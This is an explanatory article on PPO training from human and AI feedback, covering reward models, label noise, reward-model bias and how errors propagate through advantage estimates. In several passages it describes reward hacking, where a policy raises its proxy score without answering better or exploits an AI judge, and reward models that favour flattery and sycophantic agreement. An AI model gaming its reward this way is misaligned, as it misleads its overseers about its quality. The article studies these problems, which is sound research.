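# Reward noise and reward hacking in PPO training on human and AI feedback

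## How does PPO train a language model on human or AI feedback?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, after which it is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush, followed by remarks about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

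Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of turning a language model into a usable assistant. People compare the model's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give higher scores to responses people are likely to prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model compares or scores the responses. Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarisation, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it famous.

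That early work on language models usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had tested on simulated robots and video games. PPO trains the model to increase whatever score its outputs receive. But the score only estimates quality, and errors in it can make training unstable or teach the model to raise its score without answering any better.

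### From demonstrations to a reward model

Most later work follows the pipeline from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good responses written by contractors. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy, the usual name for the language model during reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, which developers use to measure how far the policy has drifted. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) skipped supervised fine-tuning with a 7-billion-parameter model, and PPO then severely damaged the model's ability to produce language.

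The next step was to collect preferences. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about 33,000 prompts gave a large number of pairs.

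The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To learn from comparisons it needs a rule that connects scores to preferences, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if $y_1$ scores one point higher than $y_2$, and to 88% if it scores two points higher.

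Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For a pair in which the labeller chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

and the optimiser minimises its average over all pairs. A pair costs 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Most of the pressure therefore falls on pairs that the reward model still has in the wrong order.

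The formula treats each choice as partly random. Even with perfect scores, it predicts that a labeller will pick the weaker of two responses 27% of the time when their scores differ by one point. The formula therefore already allows for some disagreement among labellers. But training can't separate a habit that labellers share, such as preferring the longer answer, from a preference for quality.

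Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding five points to every response's score would change nothing, and a score of zero has no fixed meaning. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. They also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters, partly because training a reward model at the largest size could be unstable.

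In practice, the reward model's score for a whole response is its output at the end-of-sequence token, which marks the response as complete. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline with open models and printed the reward model's output at each token of one short summary. The output at the end-of-sequence token was 0.65. The outputs at the ordinary tokens ranged from about −7 to 0.2, but they are not used, because the reward model's training loss adjusts only the final output.

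### Feedback from an AI model

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) replaced some of them with comparisons made by a language model. The researchers gave the model a prompt, two responses and one principle from a list they had written, and asked which response fit the principle better. The model's answers became the preference labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same, with the labels used to train a reward model that supplies the score during reinforcement learning.

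Lee and colleagues at Google, in *RLAIF* (2023), compared policies trained on AI labels with policies trained on human labels and found that human raters liked them about equally. They also described a more direct method that drops the reward model. While the policy trains, a prompted language model, or AI judge, grades each response from 1 to 10, and the grade becomes the reward. Lee and colleagues used a simpler algorithm than PPO, but both forms of AI feedback work with PPO unchanged, since PPO needs only a number for each response. With AI labels, a reward model is trained on the AI model's preferences before the policy starts to train. An AI judge grades every new response as the policy changes, so the policy can learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge itself.

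### What PPO computes

PPO treats generating text as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens before position $t$, and the action $a_t$ is the token at position $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that token. A standard run keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a critic.

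Each round starts with sampling. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Its weights at this moment define the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which matters because the weights will soon change while the responses stay fixed. The reward model then gives each finished response a score $R$. As *Safe RLHF* (2023) sets out, the score arrives only at the last token, whereas every token carries a small penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

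$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $T$ is the position of the last token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the policy gives a token a probability of 0.30 where the reference model gives it 0.20, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.405, so the penalty is about 0.02. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the term slightly increases the reward instead. The sum of the logarithms over a response, averaged over many responses, approaches the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called a KL penalty. It is meant to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

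PPO makes tokens more probable when they lead to more reward than expected. Reinforcing every token of every response with a positive score would work poorly, because zero is an arbitrary point on the scale and a mediocre answer to an easy prompt may outscore an excellent answer to a hard one. The expected reward comes from the critic, another network, which Ouyang and colleagues initialized from the reward model's weights. Its output $V(s_t)$ predicts the total reward still to come from state $s_t$. A token's advantage is the amount by which choosing it improved on that prediction.

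A first estimate of the advantage looks one token ahead:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This quantity, the temporal-difference error, is the change in the critic's prediction after token $t$, plus any reward received there. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes setting $\gamma = 1$ (no discount) as common practice in RLHF. After the last token nothing is left to predict, so $V(s_{T+1})$ is zero.

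One-step estimates rely heavily on the critic, which may be wrong. Generalised advantage estimation, which comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the later errors as well, with weights that shrink:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, $l$ counts tokens ahead, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step error remains. At $\lambda = 1$ (with no discount) the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward actually received from token $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) explains that a badly trained critic makes the updates noisier at $\lambda = 1$ but leaves them correct on average, while at lower values its mistakes bias the policy. Lambert gives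 $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common default.

The last step changes the weights. For each token PPO computes the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which starts at 1 and moves as the weights move. It then maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

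The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. With that value, the objective stops rewarding further change, and the gradient is zero, once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% more probable or a token with a negative advantage has become more than 20% less probable. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, clipping does not remove the gradient, however large the change, because the minimum selects the unclipped term. The critic trains alongside the policy on the squared difference between its predictions and the returns.

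Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without any limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ it was 0.82, and the best version that used a KL penalty instead reached 0.74. That penalty measured the distance between the new policy and the old one, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures the distance from the reference model. The networks were very small and learned from scratch, so the clip may not help as much with a language model that has already been fine-tuned. Lambert notes that many developers take only one gradient step on each batch, in which case the ratio is exactly 1 when the update is computed and the clip never applies. The KL penalty against the reference model is then the main restraint. But the open Tülu 3 models used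 four PPO iterations per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one at 405 billion to keep training stable.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the policy writes "Canberra, probably". If "Canberra" is one token, the response has four tokens: "Canberra", the comma, "probably" and the end-of-sequence token. The reward model scores the response 1.0. The policy has not yet moved from the reference model, so every KL term is zero. This example uses the settings that *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) lists for its PPO training: $\lambda = 0.95$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The critic's values are invented.

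| Token | Reward $r_t$ | Critic value before the token, $V(s_t)$ | Error $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat{A}_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| , | 0 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| probably | 0 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.21 |
| end of sequence | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The advantages are calculated backwards from the last token. Its error is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is also its advantage. For "probably" the error is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the advantage is −0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.21. The comma gets −0.2 + 0.95 × (−0.21) = −0.40, and "Canberra" gets 0.8 + 0.95 × (−0.40) = 0.42. PPO will make "Canberra" more probable and the hedge less probable. The comma's advantage is more negative than that of "probably" because the critic's prediction was highest just before the comma.

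Suppose the first gradient step raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.50 to 0.65, a ratio of 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.42 = 0.55 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.42 = 0.50. PPO takes the smaller, clipped term, which doesn't depend on the weights, so this token contributes nothing to the next step on the batch. Suppose the same step lowers the probability of "probably" from 0.20 to 0.18. Its ratio of 0.9 is inside the permitted range, and the next step will lower the probability further.

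If the reward model had wrongly scored the response in the same table 1.5 instead of 1.0, the advantage of the comma would have been 0.05 and that of "probably" 0.27. Both advantages would have changed from negative to positive, and PPO would have reinforced the hedge.

### GRPO, and how much PPO still matters

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper, keeps PPO's ratio and clip but has no critic. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so in the example above the probabilities of "Canberra" and "probably" would rise or fall together. If all the responses in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the scores don't affect the policy's update. GRPO also usually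 adds the KL penalty to the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. Dropping the critic saves the memory needed for an extra network and avoids the problem of training one well.

By 2026 much of the field used GRPO or related methods. Venkatraman and colleagues, most of whom are at Mistral AI, write that reinforcement learning for language models has shifted towards methods without a critic, and Lambert describes GRPO as particularly popular for reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues still call PPO one of the most widely adopted methods in RLHF. Both can be true because much of the recent growth has been in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no preference data is needed. Nobody seems to have counted how often each method is used, and large companies often don't publish their training methods. Researchers also still study critics. When Venkatraman and colleagues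 trained a 4-billion-parameter model with plain policy gradients, an ordinary critic beat the group average on one set of reasoning puzzles and did slightly worse on a program-reasoning task. A critic with access to extra information, such as the correct answer, did best in all their settings.

GRPO and PPO optimize the same kind of reward, so if a GRPO policy can exploit a flaw in its reward model, a PPO policy probably could too. Results about random error are harder to transfer from GRPO to PPO, because PPO's critic learns from many prompts and past batches, which should average out some of the noise, while GRPO's group average uses only a handful of scores for one prompt.

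### Proxy, true and gold reward

PPO maximises a score from a reward model or an AI judge. This score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality it is meant to measure. The two can rise together. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But PPO does not use the true reward, so it keeps maximising the proxy even if doing so no longer raises the true reward.

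Measuring the true reward throughout a training run would take many human ratings, which contain errors of their own. Researchers therefore often use a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the true reward. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy model. Researchers can then train a policy on the proxy and record both models' scores at every step, which lets them measure the gap between the two exactly. This setup is less realistic than using human ratings, because the gold model is a neural network with its own errors, and a proxy trained on its consistent labels may have different faults from one trained on human labels.

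## What kinds of error do rewards contain, and how common are they?

A reward model can be wrong in four ways, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind reliably cures only random label noise.

| Kind of error | Example | Do more comparisons of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | A tired labeller clicks the wrong response | Yes, if the mistakes have nothing to do with what the responses contain |
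| Systematic bias | Labellers favour long, flattering or bulleted answers | No, the reward model only learns the bias more precisely |
| Omitted objective | Labellers judge helpfulness and nobody asks them about safety | No, the labels never measure the missing quality |
| Unfamiliar responses | The policy starts to write text unlike anything in the comparisons | Only if the new comparisons include such text |

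Systematic bias and omitted objectives are both forms of reward misspecification. An omission is hard to detect from the data, because labels can be consistent even when they ignore an important objective. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential study of how people and AI models grade chatbots, acknowledges that it largely neglects safety and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. A reward model trained on such verdicts would learn little about penalising dangerous answers that are accurate and well written.

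### How many labels are wrong?

Papers on noisy preferences often repeat that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. One example is *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), whose sources include *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The latter paper collects noise rates from earlier work, and its range for human labels, 19% to 37%, comes from the 2023 chatbot study.

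That study recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and measured how often two of them agreed about the same pair of answers, not how many pairs were mislabelled. They agreed 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives exactly 19% and 37%, so the "noise rate" is almost certainly a disagreement rate. Gao and colleagues' range for AI labels on the same questions, 15% to 34%, also matches GPT-4's rate of disagreement with people.

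The rate at which labellers disagree overstates how often they are wrong. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each labeller independently misses it with probability $e$. Two labellers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$. A disagreement rate of 19% then implies that about 11% of labels are wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) quote two more agreement rates in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of 16%. Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time with the crowd workers who labelled HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. This implies that about 37% of the workers' labels were wrong if the researchers were always right, or about 25% if both groups erred equally often.

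Many pairs have no correct answer, though. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. The labellers disagreed over which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and attributed over 75% of them to matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. A Bradley-Terry model treats differences of taste as noise around a single ranking. Even in pairs that most labellers had called a tie, one leading reward model gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning, on average.

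To find individual labels that seem wrong, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data, and averaged the score gap between the chosen and the rejected response. For about 25% of the training pairs the average was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average despite having trained on the opposite label. The team then relabeled a validation set with GPT-4, whose labels matched the originals on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps and only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Some of the low-gap pairs may still have correct labels, since GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias against the same good answers.

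Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection of Reddit replies. The two highest figures are hard to believe as error rates, and 48% is close to what guessing would produce. The sample count for HH-RLHF, 321,600, is twice its number of training pairs, so the method apparently labelled each response good or bad on its own. But a rejected answer to an easy prompt can be better than a chosen answer to a hard one, so the predictions of a classifier given one response at a time would differ from many labels even if every comparison were right.

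For crowdsourced data like HH-RLHF, an error rate between 10% and 25% seems plausible. The commonly cited range of 20% to 40% is better read as a rate of disagreement between people than as an error rate.

### What random flips do to the reward

The simplest model of label noise, which *ROPO* (2024) calls the standard assumption, reverses every label with the same probability $e$, whatever the pair. Let $p$ be the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ before any flip. The recorded label favours $y_1$ if the labeller chose it and no flip occurred, or if the labeller chose $y_2$ and a flip did occur:

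$$\tilde{p} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $e = 0.2$, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model the gap between two rewards is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The order of the pair survives, because

$$\tilde{p} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and $1-2e$ is positive whenever fewer than half the labels flip.

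Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps the most. When 20% of labels are flipped, the gap for a preference of 0.6 falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while the gap for a preference of 0.99 falls from 4.60 to 1.35. No preference can end up above 0.8, so no gap can exceed 1.39. Flips therefore hide much of the difference between a slightly better answer and a far better one.

The shrunken gaps also no longer add up. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, then A beats C by 4.39. After the flips, the three gaps are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No set of three scores can reproduce all of these, so the Bradley-Terry fit can only approximate them. When labellers compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their total share of wins. Flips multiply each total by $1-2e$ and add the same constant to all of them, so with unlimited data the ranking stays correct. If labellers compare some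 pairs far more often than others, the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct for responses they never compared directly.

Finite data gives no such guarantee even for a single pair. With one comparison, the chance of recording the wrong winner in the example rises from 10% to 26%. The number of comparisons needed to tell a slight preference from a coin toss grows with the inverse square of the preference probability's distance from one half. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies that distance by $1-2e$, so the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. Many datasets have only one label per pair. The reward model then has to pool evidence from similar pairs, and a large network can memorise some of the wrong labels.

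Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, deliberately flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their best accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. As the formula implies, the predicted preferences moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing. Accuracy measures only whether a model ranks responses in the right order, so it doesn't reflect this shift until the model starts to rank them wrongly.

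Flipping labels reduced accuracy more on a cleaner dataset than on a noisier one. Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork, a carefully filtered dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark in which reward models pick the better of two responses. Accuracy was 84% with the original labels, 69% with 20% of them flipped and 61% with 40% flipped. The same model trained on HH-RLHF, the noisier dataset, started at 67% and fell only to 64% at the highest flip rate.

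Smaller gaps matter even when the order is right, because PPO balances the reward against the KL penalty. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$. If $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by about 81, while a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by about 8. For this pair, the flips have roughly the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Developers can undo the average shrinkage by rescaling the scores to a fixed spread before subtracting the penalty, but the gaps for obviously better answers will still have shrunk by a larger fraction than the gaps for marginally better ones.

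### When errors follow a feature

Flips do more damage when their probability depends on what the responses contain. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula with two flip rates that can differ from sample to sample. The paper applies it to ratings of single responses, but the algebra is the same for pairs:

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\mu-\nu)\,p + \nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that a true preference for $y_1$ is recorded as a preference for $y_2$, and $\nu$ is the probability of the opposite mistake.

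Let $y_1$ be a short answer that 70% of careful labellers would prefer to a longer one. Suppose labellers who ought to pick the short answer pick the long one 40% of the time, and never make the opposite mistake. Then the share of labels favouring the short answer is $\tilde{p}$ = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the long answer gets the higher reward, although only 28% of the labels are wrong. If the same share of errors had fallen at random, $\tilde{p}$ would have been 0.59 and the short answer would still have got the higher reward. This bias reverses every pair in which between 50% and 83% of careful labellers prefer the shorter answer, and more labels from the same people would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong order.

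*ROPO* notes that unequal flip rates for "first" and "second" are equivalent to equal ones, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. But shuffling the responses doesn't remove a bias towards length, which follows the longer response wherever it appears. Researchers generally can't work out $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the noisy labels alone, so *CleanRM* needs a small set of labels known to be correct.

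Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such biases in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite answers so that two versions differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across four reward models and three AI judges, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models conflicted with people most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. They conflicted least often on lists, in about 15% of pairs, because people liked the lists too.

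All four reward models had trained on the Skywork data, so the researchers could look there for the source of the biases. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses used list formatting, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. These leanings are modest, but on the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A reward model can apparently turn a slight tendency in its data into a strong bias. Training on new pairs in which the feature doesn't predict the label can weaken that bias, whereas more of the original data would reinforce it.

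*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that state-of-the-art reward models still give higher scores to flattery, overconfidence, and the writing style of particular language models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), researchers wrote prompts that each contained a user's misconception. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the misconception and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The responses that agreed scored higher on average for a substantial share of the prompts.

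Some correlations between a feature and the reward are justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers often contain more information, so part of the link between length and reward is deserved. Scores also tend to level off beyond roughly 100 tokens. Ignoring length completely would therefore introduce another error into the reward.

### How much identical reward models disagree

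Reward models trained on the same data can score the same response differently. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten scorers on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs with identical settings. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged above 4, a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gaps between the scores of chosen and rejected responses also varied, so the scorers differed in how much better they rated one response than another. Part of the spread in individual scores could still be harmless, since only differences between scores matter. All ten scorers were small output layers on one shared, frozen model, and ten complete reward models might show a different spread.

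Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and scored the same pairs of responses with each. For a request for a singer's home address, the refusal scored 9.16 points higher than the other response on average, with a standard deviation of 0.99 across the models. For a request for help with a running routine, both responses were clarifying questions, and the average gap was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so which one scored higher was close to random between training runs. These standard deviations are smaller than in Banerjee and Gopalan's test, perhaps because Wang's models had already seen the pairs during training.

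Reward models have more trouble scoring responses unlike their training data, and more data alone does little to help. Shen and colleagues found that enlarging a dataset often didn't improve results on RewardBench and sometimes made them worse. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-focused dataset, did best on the benchmark's safety questions at every dataset size, and 10,000 of its examples gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Trouble with unfamiliar responses matters in PPO because training changes the policy's responses and can make them less like the ones the labellers compared.

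A PPO run normally uses only one of the many reward models that the same data could have produced. Reward model errors may differ randomly from one reward model training run to the next, but a frozen model gives the same response the same score every time. Sampling that response again therefore won't average out the error, and the policy can learn to repeat the response if its score is too high.

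## What does a noisy reward do to a PPO run?

PPO receives one score per response, assigned at the last token, so an error in the score first affects only that token's reward. How much it then affects the advantages of earlier tokens depends on the settings of generalised advantage estimation and on what the critic has already learned.

### From the final score to each token

Suppose the reward model scores a response too high by an amount $e$. The mistake enters only the last temporal-difference error, $\delta_T$, so the advantage of the token at position $t$ receives

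$$(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\, e$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the last token receives the whole error. A token 10 steps before the end receives 60% of it, a token 50 steps before the end about 8%, and a token 100 steps before the end 0.6%. These shares add up to about $20e$ in any long response. At $\lambda = 1$, every token receives the full error.

The error also reaches the policy through the critic. PPO trains the critic towards a target equal to the estimated advantage plus the critic's old prediction, so each target contains the same share of $e$ as the advantage. Random errors mostly cancel across responses, but if the reward model makes the same mistake whenever some feature appears, the critic learns to predict that mistake.

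An accurate critic identifies the token responsible for a reward just as well when the reward is a mistake. Suppose a reward model adds one undeserved point to any response that opens with a compliment. The compliment is one token, 100 steps before the end, and the policy writes it 10% of the time. At first the compliment receives only 0.006 points of the error directly. Once the critic has learned the pattern, its prediction includes 0.1 undeserved points before the compliment and 1.0 after it, so the compliment's advantage contains 0.9 points of error.

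Some researchers try to avoid this slow route by splitting the score among the tokens directly. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting a noisy score too finely can make training less stable, because people judge whole responses and the reward model has little reliable information about single tokens. Their method divides the score among sentences first, then among the tokens of each sentence. It estimates a sentence's contribution by replacing the sentence with variants and scoring the response again. If the two scores have independent errors of equal size, their difference has an error 1.4 times as large as that of either score, while one sentence usually contributes only part of the total. Chen and colleagues reduce this noise by using several variants per sentence and report more stable training, though their first step still depends on differences between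 noisy scores.

### Why larger batches cure only random error

The effect of a whole batch is easiest to see if each response counts as a single action. With $N$ responses, correct advantages $A_i$ and reward errors $e_i$, the estimated gradient before clipping is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (A_i + e_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the reward errors are independent and average zero for every response, they don't change the expected gradient. They add variance to the gradient estimate in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the typical size of the added noise.

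Now let the error be a fixed function of the prompt and the response, $b(x,y)$. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[b(x,y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the direction that increases the average error fastest. It doesn't depend on $N$, so a larger batch only makes our estimate of it more precise. A constant error is harmless because its gradient is zero.

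An AI judge that samples its verdicts can give the same response different grades, so part of its error is random. A frozen reward model makes the same error every time it scores a given response, even if that error began as random mistakes in the labels. If these fixed errors vary erratically from one response to another, they partly cancel while the policy's responses are varied, much like random noise. They stop cancelling once the policy produces the overrated responses more often.

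PPO's clip does little to filter out reward errors, because it only limits how far one batch moves a token's probability. If a random error makes a token's advantage positive, the next batch may reverse the change. A systematic error can recur across batches, and ten successive increases of 20% would make the token about six times as probable.

Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This removes any constant offset, but it can make noise matter more late in training. Suppose the true advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 0.3, so noise makes up 8% of the variance. As the policy improves and its responses become more alike, the standard deviation of the true advantages might fall to 0.1. Noise then makes up 90% of the variance, and rescaling multiplies the advantages by about three, so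 the update is as large as before but consists mostly of noise. GRPO rescales within each group, so the same thing can happen on any single prompt whose responses are equally good. PPO should be less affected because it pools many prompts.

### Early evidence from PPO runs

In 2023 the main difficulty was getting PPO to train a language model at all. Zheng and colleagues, in the first *Secrets of RLHF* paper, describe repeated failed runs and a strong sensitivity to settings. They found that the reward and the loss were poor guides to a run's stability. The policy's KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, the length of its responses, and its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) were more informative. They concluded that limiting how far the policy moved mattered most, and that the reward model's quality set an upper bound on the policy's. Their version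 of PPO, PPO-max, combines implementation choices tuned to work together, and it allowed longer training runs than ordinary PPO for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

For the second *Secrets of RLHF* paper, from 2024, Wang and colleagues ranked the pairs in HH-RLHF by the average score gap across ten reward models, then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the ranking. On the validation set, models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other six tenths gave useful models. Training only on the tenth with the largest gaps was not the best choice, because the loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned superficial patterns.

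Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the labels of the lowest 20% and softened others. With label smoothing, the loss treats a recorded choice as, say, 90% likely to be right instead of certain. The loss for a pair is then lowest at a score gap of 2.2 points, whereas with a hard label it keeps falling as the gap grows. They also required larger gaps for pairs with stronger preferences. PPO was more stable with reward models trained in these ways, and the final policies were better. Reversing labels by a vote of reward models is risky, though, because if all ten models share a bias, the vote will reverse labels that were right.

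### PPO with clean and noisy reward models

Zhang, Jing and colleagues later ran a more controlled test for their work on collaborative reward modeling. They trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one on clean labels and one with 30% of the labels flipped at random, and ran PPO with each. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the gold reward model.

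The gold score kept improving with the clean reward model but fell late in training with the noisy one. The policy trained with the noisy model also moved further from the reference model. On helpfulness prompts, the final policies had win rates of 74.3% (clean) and 48.7% (noisy). These add up to more than 100%, so both policies must have been compared with a common baseline, probably the supervised fine-tuning responses that the paper uses elsewhere, with GPT-4 as the judge.

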